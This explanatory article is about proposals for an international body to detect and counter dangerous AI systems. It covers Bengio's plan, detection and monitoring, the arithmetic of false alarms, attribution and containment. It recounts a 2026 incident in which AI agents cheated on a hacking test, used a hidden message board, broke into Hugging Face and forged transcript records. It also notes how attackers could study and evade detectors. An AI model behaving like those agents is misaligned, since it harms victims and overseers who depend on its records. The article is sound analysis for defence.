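# An international body to detect and counter dangerous AI systems

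## The proposal and where it came from

An international defence body for AI is a proposed organisation that would build its own tools to detect and counter dangerous AI systems developed by others. No organisation with such a mandate appears to exist. The proposal starts from the fact that a state can enforce its laws only against people and companies within its reach. Somebody may build a dangerous system where no regulator can stop it, and it is unclear who would detect that system or act against it.

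Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, proposed in 2023 that governments fund a network of independent laboratories in several countries. The laboratories' only job would be to defend humanity against dangerous AI systems. Bengio has since changed parts of the plan, and in 2026 two governments put money into a related project.

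### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The frontier moves quickly. Yoshua Bengio recalled in a statement to a US Senate forum that the most advanced model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten (*Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023).

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run and alter the model. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights. Altering an open-weight model can be cheap. Bengio gave the example of Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model whose safety protections could be removed with a few hundred dollars and a little effort. A government also cannot keep track of an open-weight model, because the copies are on countless machines and nobody has a list of them.

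A dangerous AI system is one that can cause severe harm across borders, either through misuse, when people direct it to do harm, or through loss of control, when it pursues harmful goals that its operators did not choose or can no longer stop. Bengio's essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), uses "rogue AI" to cover both, defining it as a powerful system that tries to carry out harmful goals, whether or not any human intended the outcome. He leaves aside the harm that AI does as a faulty tool, such as discrimination against women or people of colour. In a 2024 paper, *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, he uses "rogue AI" only for loss of control and lists an adversary's use of AI as a separate threat.

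The difference between misuse and loss of control affects what a defence body could do. Misuse involves a person or a state, whom others can deter, arrest or bargain with. After a loss of control, the operator may want the system stopped as much as anyone else does. Some cases involve both. Bengio gave the example of a person who instructs a powerful autonomous system to make its own preservation its primary goal. The instruction is deliberate, and the loss of control follows from it. A body with a mandate for only one of the two would have to classify such a case before it could act.

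### The argument for a "Plan B"

In July 2023 Bengio told a subcommittee of the US Senate that human-level AI could arrive within two decades, and possibly within a few years. His *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) contains three recommendations. Governments should regulate AI through mandatory standards and independent audits, and use criminal law against the development of systems with dangerous capabilities. They should pay for far more research on AI safety and governance, which researchers should publish openly. They should also invest immediately in countermeasures against rogue AI. Highly secure laboratories in several countries would develop these countermeasures under multilateral oversight.

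Countermeasures are meant for cases where other protections fail. They would be unnecessary if every country enforced good rules or every developer adopted a method for building safe AI. Bengio expects regulation to have gaps. Some countries will have weak rules or none, and companies and armed forces may skimp on safety because they are competing with one another. Terrorists and organised criminals will deliberately ignore the rules, and other developers will break them through negligence. The rules may also come too late or be wrong, since researchers are still unclear on how to evaluate catastrophic risks from AI. Bengio considers even the tiniest probability of a nuclear war, a potent bioweapon or human extinction unacceptable, so he argues that humanity needs a "Plan B" beyond regulation.

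It is hard to dispute that regulation will fail to stop some dangerous AI systems. The argument that no probability of catastrophe is small enough to accept is weaker than it seems, because it also applies to the probability that the defenders cause one, by losing control of a defensive AI or by handing it to a government that wants to dominate others. Bengio is aware of this, and most of his design is meant to keep that probability low.

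Bengio asks for laboratories because he thinks the defenders will need AI of their own. He imagines automated trolls on social media that each study the person they are meant to influence and argue with that person individually. He also imagines millions of computer viruses, coordinated in a way no human team could devise, and bioweapons developed with an AI system's help. Existing cybersecurity is based on experience with human attackers. He reasons that if the enemy is smarter than humans, it is logical to use help that is too.

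This is the most demanding step in the proposal, because Bengio also says that nobody knows how to build an AI system that is guaranteed to be safe. Even a slight misalignment between what people want from a system and what it pursues could give a defensive AI goals such as self-preservation or the pursuit of power. The plan depends on safe defensive AI, so the countermeasures cannot safely advance faster than the safety research in his second recommendation. Bengio drew the same conclusion in December 2023, when he warned the Senate forum that without further progress on control, governments must not set off an AI race and create the danger they want to avoid.

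### The design, and his reasons for it

In a summary on his blog, *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, Bengio says the plan depends on avoiding a single point of failure and an excessive concentration of power, and on strong governance with an international and democratic mandate. The plan's features follow from these aims.

The proposal calls for several laboratories in several countries. Bengio argues that if one of them creates a rogue AI, by accident or on purpose, the rogue system will face several good ones of at least equal capability, provided the laboratories have been sharing their progress. Likewise, if one member country ceases to be a democracy, the others will have comparable AI power to balance it. He also expects better science from groups that try different approaches and compete a little, and he notes that the early advances in deep learning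 came from just a few laboratories. Another reason for involving several countries is that computer viruses cross borders, so a defence may work only if many governments cooperate.

Bengio later described the same choice as a path between two dangers. If developers release the most capable models openly, terrorists can have them too. If one closed system is far ahead of all others, an authoritarian takeover, a leak or a loss of control leaves everyone else defenceless. He argued that several closed laboratories that share with one another would avoid both dangers. This works only if equal capability is enough for defence. If attacking is easier than defending, several equal systems may fail to contain one rogue system, and each extra laboratory is another place where a rogue could arise or a thief could copy the weights. Whether several laboratories would be safer depends on facts about attack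 and defence that nobody had in 2023.

The laboratories would keep their defensive methods secret, because a criminal or an AI system with internet access could use published research to design an attack that gets around the defence. They would also keep secret any advance that makes AI more capable. Bengio expects rogue AIs to draw on the latest published research, so unpublished advances would keep the defenders ahead. He compares this to military research, except that he expects the conflict to be between humanity and rogue AIs. The laboratories should still share discoveries with safe uses in medicine or climate research, and he thinks all countries should probably receive some of the safety methods. This secrecy could make it hard for outsiders to trust such a body.

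The laboratories would be non-profit and non-governmental, although governments would provide most of the money. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, Bengio said at the July 2023 hearing that the aim of making money should not be mixed with that of defending humanity. He argues in the essay that a company would hold back discoveries from the other laboratories because its investors want a growing market share. It would also favour products that sell, and an AI that cannot act autonomously is safer but has far fewer commercial uses. Governments could also misuse the work to dominate foreign armies, foreign economies or their own political opponents. Bengio would therefore have democratic governments negotiate the funding together so that they can agree to rule out such aims.

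The rules of the network would also forbid the laboratories to use AI to achieve military or economic dominance, because the attempt would start an arms race in which safety comes second. The ban leaves room for cooperation with security services. In *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (2023), submitted to a US advisory committee, Bengio wanted the laboratories to coordinate closely with the national security agencies of the member countries, partly to learn about threats and vulnerabilities and partly to get the defences deployed. So the ministries that the ban is meant to restrain would also supply the laboratories with information and be the main users of their work. A written rule alone will not settle which of that work counts as protection and which as a pursuit of advantage.

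Bengio proposes a multilateral umbrella organisation above the laboratories. It would coordinate their work, set governance rules and safety standards for all of them, and perhaps pool computing resources and some of the funding. It would also work with a globally representative body that sets safety protocols for all countries, including non-democratic ones and those that stay out of the research. A link to an institution such as the United Nations should keep power from concentrating in a few rich countries at the expense of the Global South.

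Bengio had in mind a much smaller membership than the UN's. He wrote of like-minded democracies, "maybe Five Eyes" (the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). It is unclear how neutral such a coalition could be. Yet in the same statement he put talks with China first, writing that the United States and China should agree on principles for managing AI risks and commit not to use powerful AI in military attacks or to destabilise each other's government and economy. The coalition would do the classified research, while a much wider group of states would agree on the rules.

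The plan got a name that autumn, when the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published D'Agostino's interview with him under the headline "'AI Godfather' Yoshua Bengio: We need a humanity defense organization".

### What Bengio has said since

By December 2023 Bengio was proposing a more ambitious network of government-funded, non-profit *frontier* laboratories, which would build the most capable systems as well as defences. He also proposed a board with members from civil society, independent academia and other countries. In the 2024 paper he turned to the question of who should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with human-level ability across a broad range of cognitive skills). He distinguished four threats: adversaries who use AI, damage to democratic processes, a seizure of power by whoever controls the first superhuman system, and loss of control. He wrote that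 addressing only one could be a monumental mistake, since a country that races to beat its adversaries makes the other dangers worse.

An analogy in the same paper helps show where the defence body would fit. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, does research, and its host countries have obligations to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a separate organisation under a separate treaty. AI would likewise need one institution to build and another to check. Both organisations are intergovernmental, created and governed by states, though Bengio calls them non-governmental. The error matters a little because in 2023 he proposed laboratories at arm's length from governments, and neither organisation is quite that independent.

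In 2025 Bengio turned to the plan's technical gap, the lack of a safe AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces the risks to agency (a system's ability to plan, act and pursue goals on its own) and proposes a "Scientist AI" as a safer path. In a talk that April, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), Bengio described it as an AI without goals of its own that tries to understand the world and can serve as a monitor and guardrail for systems that do act. He founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build it.

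In November 2025 Bengio was one of 29 co-authors of *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo about "bridge powers", countries with real strengths in AI that cannot sustain frontier development alone. The memo puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%, and urges the bridge powers to pool computing, talent and data to build frontier models together. The proposed structure resembles the 2023 network, but its purpose is now sovereignty, competitiveness and assured access, and the promised benefits to member states include stronger military capabilities. This does not contradict a ban on seeking dominance, and a memo with so many co-authors may not reflect Bengio's own view on every point. But it presents national advantage as a reason to found the laboratories, whereas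 the 2023 essay tried to keep national advantage out of them.

Bengio still raised the older concern in a December essay, *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025). Its abstract lists the risks of destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs, and in it he asks states to manage the technology as a global public good. In March 2026 he combined the two lines of argument before a committee of the Canadian Senate. According to the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026), he said export controls could cut a country off from foreign models overnight, so Canada should build safe frontier AI with like-minded countries. He said the only stable long-term option was international coordination of such systems, and admitted that this sounded idealistic.

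In September 2026, two months after a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the platform Hugging Face, Canada and Germany awarded LawZero C$300 million, as reported in The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. Digi24's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” spune că reglementarea AI se apropie de un punct*, which relays an interview with *The Guardian*, gives the amount as "up to" C$300 million. The two governments had already named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation in February, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). In an interview the day before the award, Bengio compared AI to nuclear weapons as an international challenge and asked for institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards to govern it.

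LawZero is the government-funded project closest to the 2023 proposal. It is a non-profit with public money from more than one country, and it works on AI that could restrain other AI. But it is a single organisation, and it is building a guardrail, which restrains only the agents of operators who choose to install it. Plan B was meant to deal with everyone else's agents.

### Bodies that defend, and bodies that do something else

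Many proposals for "an international AI body" concern organisations with functions other than detecting and countering dangerous AI systems. Bengio signed one such proposal in October 2026, when he and Geoffrey Hinton joined some 400 scientists in an open letter, summarised in The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight*. They want an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and to keep a registry of serious security incidents.

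In his Senate testimony, Bengio asked for a UN agency modeled on the IAEA, whose inspectors check whether states keep their commitments on nuclear material. This agency would be separate from the defensive laboratories. Its inspectors would have no AI treaty to work under, and Bengio wrote in 2024 that there was no reliable way to verify compliance with an AI agreement.

Bengio co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has an advisory role. Its first report is meant to give all governments a common body of evidence, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition draws on 100 experts and covers the risks of general-purpose AI in 220 pages, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*.

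A hypothetical case shows the difference. An AI system that no authority has heard of starts copying itself between servers in a dozen countries and breaking into hospitals. The standards agency would have rules that the developer had not followed. The inspectorate could have visited the developer's data centre if it had known about it and the host state had let it in. The scientific panel would describe the episode in its next annual report. The defence body would have to detect the system, work out how it operates, warn the hospitals, and give them or the governments concerned a way to stop it.

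One organisation could in principle combine several of these functions. Bengio wanted the UN agency to standardise cybersecurity countermeasures, which the laboratories would presumably have invented. But some functions require more power than others. An adviser needs evidence, and an inspector needs the right to enter. A defender, if Bengio is right that only advanced AI can hold off advanced AI, needs models about as capable as the ones it may have to face, and whoever has those can also attack with them. The debate therefore concerns both whether such a body should exist and whether it can have the access it needs without becoming a threat itself.

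## Detecting a dangerous AI system built by someone else

Before the defence body could help the hospitals in the hypothetical case above, it would have to find out that an AI system was attacking them. If it started looking earlier, it might find only a training run that the developer had kept secret, or a finished model with a dangerous capability. Later it might find an operation carried out mostly by AI agents (systems that do tasks by themselves, for example by running commands on a computer), or an agent running outside its developer's control. Different parties hold the evidence for each of these four things, and an international body would hold hardly any of it.

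### An undeclared training run

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and usually weeks or months of computing, so a large run is hard to hide completely. Chip makers know their customers, cloud companies know who rents their machines, and grid operators know how much power a data centre draws. Intelligence services can watch the buildings by satellite. The defence body would have to get most of this information from companies and governments, although it could buy satellite images itself.

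Records of power use and chip sales show that somebody has the means to train a frontier model, but they are much weaker evidence that somebody is training one. A data centre that runs a chatbot for millions of users also draws a lot of power day and night. Sales records are much less useful once the first buyer resells the chips, and a developer that wants to hide a training run can spread it over several sites or rent capacity under several names. The best evidence of purpose would come from people, such as an employee who talks to outsiders or an intelligence source. A neutral body would find their accounts hard to check, and an intelligence service might refuse to explain the basis for its claims.

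Small training runs would almost entirely escape detection. Someone who strips the protections from an open-weight model, as in Bengio's Llama 2 example, doesn't need a large data centre or much power.

Finding undeclared training runs also depends on an agreement that obliges developers to report runs above a certain size. Without one, the body could map the world's data centres but could not tell a violation from ordinary business. Even then, declarations would do little to show which systems are dangerous. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from OpenAI, which was already known to train large models.

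### A dangerous capability in a finished model

The usual way to find a dangerous capability is to give the model tasks that require it, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, and record how many it completes. The developer can run these tests at any time. An AI security institute can run them if the developer grants access or the law requires it, and anyone with the hardware can test an open-weight model. Without access, an outsider has to rely on published scores, users' reports and incidents.

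Some models never reach an outside tester. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI named two models that took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards. The other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. A rule requiring outside tests before release would not have covered the prototype, and the defence body would have had to learn that the prototype existed before it could test it.

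Access to the model may not be enough, because test results depend on the set-up. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during a hacking evaluation. When OpenAI added the instructions and software of the ChatGPT product, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. An outsider who tested only the product version could therefore be reassured about a model that behaves very differently in the laboratory.

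The number of copies matters too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review of the incident by an organisation that tests frontier models, describes agents that together reached milestones they could not have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments that put their own task at risk to get information for the others. A tester who runs one copy at a time would not see this behaviour.

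Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to reveal. The Hugging Face attack happened during a capability test, which OpenAI ran with safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. A defence body that tested the most dangerous models would need to run its tests in much the same way, and would take on the same risk.

### An operation in progress and an agent outside control

An operation that someone ordered can look identical to the victim as one carried out by an AI agent that nobody is directing. Both may appear as an intrusion that runs day and night, at a scale few human teams could sustain. Whoever runs the system has the evidence needed to tell them apart.

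The victim's security logs are usually the first evidence of an operation. Hosting companies and network operators can see some of the traffic between machines. If the attackers use a commercial model, its developer can also see their requests. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, in which AI agents carried out an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. If a group runs an open-weight model on its own computers, no developer can see its requests, so investigators would depend on victims and network operators. They would miss slow operations hidden in ordinary traffic and would not hear from victims who keep poor logs or stay silent to protect their reputation.

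When an AI agent is outside its developer's control, the best evidence is normally the developer's transcripts. These record each action the agent takes and often its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a task before it acts. If the agent copies itself to computers elsewhere, the developer no longer gets these records. The remaining signs would be odd accounts at hosting companies, unexplained computing bills, and reports from victims.

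The Hugging Face agents worked through other companies' machines, but OpenAI could stop them by shutting down its own workloads. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down every workload that used the prototype's family of models. They then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. An outside body would have more trouble than a developer searching its own premises, because it would be looking for a model whose location nobody has recorded.

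### Who noticed the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. The agents that attacked it were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, and their attempts to cheat on the test led to the attack. The sequence of events below combines OpenAI's technical report with Hugging Face's first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who | What happened |
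|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | Saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders | Traced a security alert to agents in a hacking evaluation and advised that the evaluation could continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI's responders | Found that agents had taken over an internal service, and took it offline; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
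| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents | Broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Disclosed the intrusion, which it had detected earlier that week and reported to law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI | Received an alert about further activity inside its own network |
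| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Compared evidence and found that they were probably investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Disclosed its part publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research | Published their reports |

Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems before the developer understood what its agents had done. Hugging Face uses a language model to separate security signals from daily noise, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. It then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually have taken days. Hugging Face says it has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. Its earlier alerts were probably slower, since the attackers had moved through its systems over a weekend.

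OpenAI had known part of what happened for weeks. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) summarized the technical report as an account of warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July were correct. Responders to the first alert found the message board, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp its significance. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

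A whistleblower was unlikely to have warned an outside body in June, because whistleblowers report what they recognise as dangerous, and the people who saw these signs mostly took them for a problem with an evaluation. A duty to report certain events, whatever the staff think of them, might have worked better, though it would also have produced many unimportant reports.

On 20 July, the public still had only Hugging Face's account of the breach. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported the company's statement that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion, and described the breach as one of the first documented cases of its kind. OpenAI (2026) published the missing part of the account the next day.

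The other incident that summer, access to Australia's Medicare system in June, took much longer to come out. OpenAI learned of it in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after it happened. In the Hugging Face case, the probable source was discovered one week after the attack ended. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion and disclosed it publicly, so OpenAI could compare that account with its own records. A defence body that relied on developers' reports would probably have heard about the Medicare access in September.

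In the Medicare case, OpenAI took at least a month to learn what had happened, and then between ten days and about six weeks to tell the government. A legal deadline for reporting would shorten only the second delay.

### What an outsider could have established

Suppose the defence body had existed in July 2026, Hugging Face had asked it for help on the 13th, and OpenAI had said nothing.

The body would have had plenty of evidence to examine. Hugging Face later published a forensic timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length. It covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days between 9 and 13 July, or roughly 160 an hour. Hugging Face reconstructed them from its own records and from logs it recovered from a third party's machine, which the agents had used as a base. An outside body would have needed the same third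 party's cooperation, or a legal way to get the logs without it.

The body could have used this evidence to describe how the attacker moved and what it took, and to show that the attacker was almost certainly automated. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets whose names suggested a connection with hacking benchmarks, so the body might have guessed that the culprit was somebody running such a benchmark. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server, which with luck would have given the body a suspect.

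It would not have had much more than that. A server name can mean that the server's owner attacked, that the attacker had first broken into the owner's systems, or that somebody planted the name to mislead investigators. Hugging Face's first public account, on 16 July, gave two possibilities for the model behind the attack: a commercial model whose protections somebody had bypassed, or an open-weight model with no restrictions. Neither was right, and the account did not list an accident inside a leading laboratory as a possibility.

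Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI, the developer. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the chain of thought intact. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, whereas Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent". The transcripts also showed agents reasoning their way into the attack while noting that it was outside their assigned task. This reasoning is the main basis for calling the event a loss of control, and evidence from the victim's side could not have revealed it.

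The logs also led to a different explanation of the attack. Hugging Face had concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions. According to METR, their main purpose was apparently to learn how the automatic scoring worked, because they wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. If METR is right, protecting the solutions better would do little to address the cause of the attack.

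Even with this access, the investigators could not settle many questions. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions and a limited period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7–13 July. METR puts the formal start at 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or the company's response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, though METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where the report notes otherwise. The investigators could not run the prototype and had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves.

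Their account improved with each visit. They began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196, including some from the first set, and they substantially expanded and revised the report. If they had stopped after the two days first planned, the public would have a less complete account and probably would not know that anything was missing.

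The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence, falsifying records in at least 7% of the transcripts. Every case the investigators found was a small experiment and easy to spot, but they may have missed more successful forgeries. By 19 July agents also had administrator access to the system that held the message board, so they could have altered the board before OpenAI copied it a day later. METR thinks material changes are unlikely but cannot rule them out.

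The transcripts were also long, many running to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and METR says it cannot rule out that the model gave a misleading picture in places. A defence body would face the same choice between reading a small sample carefully and trusting an AI system to read everything.

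According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants deeper access in future cases, including the means to search training data for similar incidents and, ideally, experiments that remove parts of the data to see which parts caused the behaviour. METR also depends on companies inviting it to investigate. Its staff write that they were conscious of the risk of discouraging other companies from letting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A body with a legal right to the records would face less of this pressure.

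### Why most alarms would be false

Even if evidence exists, the defence body would have to find it among an enormous number of harmless events. Suppose the body, or a developer on its behalf, screens sessions, where a session is one continuous piece of work by an AI system. The numbers that follow are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic, and nobody has measured them.

Let *p* be the share of sessions that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous sessions that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless sessions that it wrongly flags. Then:

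**share of alarms that are real = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)**

The top of the fraction counts the correct alarms, and the bottom counts all alarms. Suppose 1 in 100,000 sessions is dangerous (*p*), and the detector flags 95% of dangerous sessions (*s*) and 0.1% of safe ones (*f*). Of ten million sessions, 100 are dangerous, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900, which makes about 10,000 false alarms. Even with a detector that seems this accurate, only 95 of about 10,095 alarms, or 0.94%, are real.

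A higher catch rate hardly helps. A detector that found every dangerous session and still flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones would raise the share of real alarms only to 0.99%. The false-alarm rate matters far more:

| Harmless sessions wrongly flagged | False alarms in ten million sessions | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10,000 | 0.94% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
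| 1 in 100,000 | about 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 10 | 90% |

For half the alarms to be real, there must be as many correct alarms as false ones, so *p* × *s* must equal (1 − *p*) × *f*. The required false alarm rate, *f*, is therefore *p* × *s* / (1 − *p*), or about 0.0000095. That is one false alarm in roughly 105,000 harmless sessions, about a hundredth of the example detector's rate. The required rate is close to the rate of dangerous sessions whenever such sessions are rare and the detector catches most of them.

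If an analyst needs one hour per alarm, finding 95 real cases with the first detector takes more than 10,000 hours, or a year's work for five or six people. At the break-even point, finding the same 95 cases takes 190 hours.

The body could make alarms more reliable by screening only sessions that already look suspicious, such as those connected with an account that a victim has reported. If 1 in 1,000 of these were dangerous, about half of the original detector's alarms would be real. Good incident reports are therefore very useful, because the body can use them to decide where to look. The body could also pass every alarm to a second detector with the same error rates. If the two detectors' mistakes were independent, about 90 of the 95 real cases and 10 of the 10,000 false alarms would remain, so nine out of ten remaining alarms would be real.

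That last assumption is unlikely to hold. Two detectors will tend to flag the same harmless sessions, because some legitimate work looks just like an attack. When Hugging Face investigated an attack, it first sent the logs to commercial frontier models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face finished the analysis with an open-weight model on its own computers. A second filter with similar training might well have blocked the same requests.

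An attack involving hundreds of agents may also be easier to catch than a single session, because the detector has many chances to notice at least one agent, unless they all evade it in the same way. But the 5% of dangerous sessions that the detector misses would not be random, because a capable attacker would study the detector and try to evade it.

None of this measures how well real detectors work. OpenAI ran the automatic review system from its products on some of the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, and reports that it would have flagged many dangerous actions. This test gives evidence about *s*, but it can't measure the false-alarm rate *f*, which requires a large sample of harmless work. OpenAI has also searched millions of past runs for misaligned behaviour. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, every million harmless runs would produce a thousand false alarms for its staff to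 check.

An international body that acts on a false lead may wrongly accuse a developer or a state, whereas a company that follows one loses only a few hours. After two or three such mistakes, governments would stop heeding the body's warnings. It would therefore have to investigate before speaking publicly, even though a real attack might get worse in the meantime.

### Attribution

Detecting a dangerous act may not reveal who is responsible for it. Attribution means establishing which system, developer or state is behind an act, and for AI it may include establishing whether anyone intended it. By 16 July, Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion but had not attributed it to anyone.

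In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American research organisation, examined how much this matters to the people who would have to respond. They ran a scenario called "Robot Insurgency" four times over two months from the spring of 2025, for about two hours each time. The participants played members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, which brings together the heads of the main departments, and had to recommend a course of action to the President. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

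In the first turn, the participants learned that a massive cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There were similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was behind them. In the second turn, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through digital systems worldwide and had started to take over factories, and their motives were unknown.

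Current or former senior officials filled seven of the 50 places in the four groups, government staff filled ten, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. The mix varied a lot between groups. The third had no senior officials, and everyone in the fourth had government experience.

In every run, the first turn became an argument about who was behind the attack. If it was China, the participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI (here in the narrow sense of a loss of control), they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the spread. The participants saw that they could not do all of these together, because mobilising against China would ruin the cooperation needed to stop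 a rogue AI.

They did find measures that made sense even before the attacker was identified, such as hardening critical infrastructure. But they wanted a quick way to find out where an AI agent came from and who owned it, and a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. In all four runs they also wanted a back channel to China, set up before any crisis.

The exercise is good evidence of what such people would want to know, and weaker evidence of what would work. The facilitators told the players the answer in the second turn, so nobody had to find it or persuade a sceptical ally that it was true. RAND wrote the scenario to emphasise loss of control and made small changes between runs. All the players took American roles. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that used the same general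 method with governments in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, fifteen to twenty senior officials played Cabinet members in a simulated AI crisis.

The American players also did not need an international body to get what they wanted. Some suggested that the US government could analyze AI systems itself, or that this could be done through a rapid partnership with the AI laboratories. The case for an international body rests on the need to persuade other countries. If Washington announced that a Chinese model had attacked American hospitals, or that its own rogue system had done so by accident, Beijing would have reason to doubt it. Both governments might find it easier to believe a body with staff from several countries and access to the evidence. But they might also refuse it that access, which would make its findings much less reliable.

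The security expert Bruce Schneier similarly asked readers of his blog, Schneier on Security, to imagine that the model in the July attack had come from a Chinese company. He wrote that this would have been an international crisis. The technical facts could have been identical, including an evaluation that went wrong and agents that nobody had told to attack. If the American government had only the victim's logs, it would have seen an automated intrusion into an important AI platform and the name of a Chinese server. RAND's players were ready to treat a Chinese attack as an act of war.

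RAND's fictional government got its answer after a week. The real answer also took about a week, counting from the end of the attack, but it was unusually easy to get. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had left in an account with another company, and it contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and that its own investigation had turned up the same account. Each company had part of the evidence, and both were willing to share it. A state that had ordered such an attack would have had good reason to withhold its part.

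## Countering a dangerous AI system

Once the defence body knows roughly what is attacking the hospitals and where it is running, it can try to limit the harm. The mildest step is to tell the hospitals which flaw to repair, which hardly anyone would object to. The most extreme is to damage the internet or the electricity supply, which the dangerous system needs but everyone else needs too. The options in between are requests to the companies that run the system, police seizures, and remote attacks on computers in a country that has not agreed to them.

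*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containment from threat neutralisation. Containment takes away the computers, networks or power that the system needs, while neutralisation removes the system itself. If responders lift containment before neutralisation is complete, the threat returns. The paper also treats accidents differently from adversarial systems. When several AI systems have accidentally driven one another into a harmful loop, breaking the link between them may end it, so an automatic circuit breaker like those on stock exchanges could be enough. A system that works against its operators will adapt to each measure and may leave dormant copies on scattered devices, so the paper proposes a planned series of increasingly severe measures, each authorised separately. The framework covers only catastrophes and has not been tested in a real one.

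### Warning and repairing the targets

The defence body tells the owners of likely targets how the system gets in. The owners then install a software update, replace stolen passwords or disconnect a machine until a repair is available. In July 2026, Hugging Face replaced credentials that OpenAI's agents had taken, without outside help. Only the owner has to agree, and nobody has to know who is behind the attack. In Smith and colleagues' exercise, the players could therefore recommend protecting infrastructure while still arguing about whether to blame China.

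Some owners of vulnerable systems cannot act on a warning. A hospital may depend on a scanner whose maker no longer updates the software, or may have nobody on duty who can install a fix. If the flaw is new, the maker may need days to write one. Until then, a public warning would alert other attackers to the flaw, and a private one would not reach most of the people at risk. Updates can also break working equipment, and a hospital that disconnects its patient records has to manage without them. An AI system that finds new flaws quickly could exploit them while owners are still fixing the old ones.

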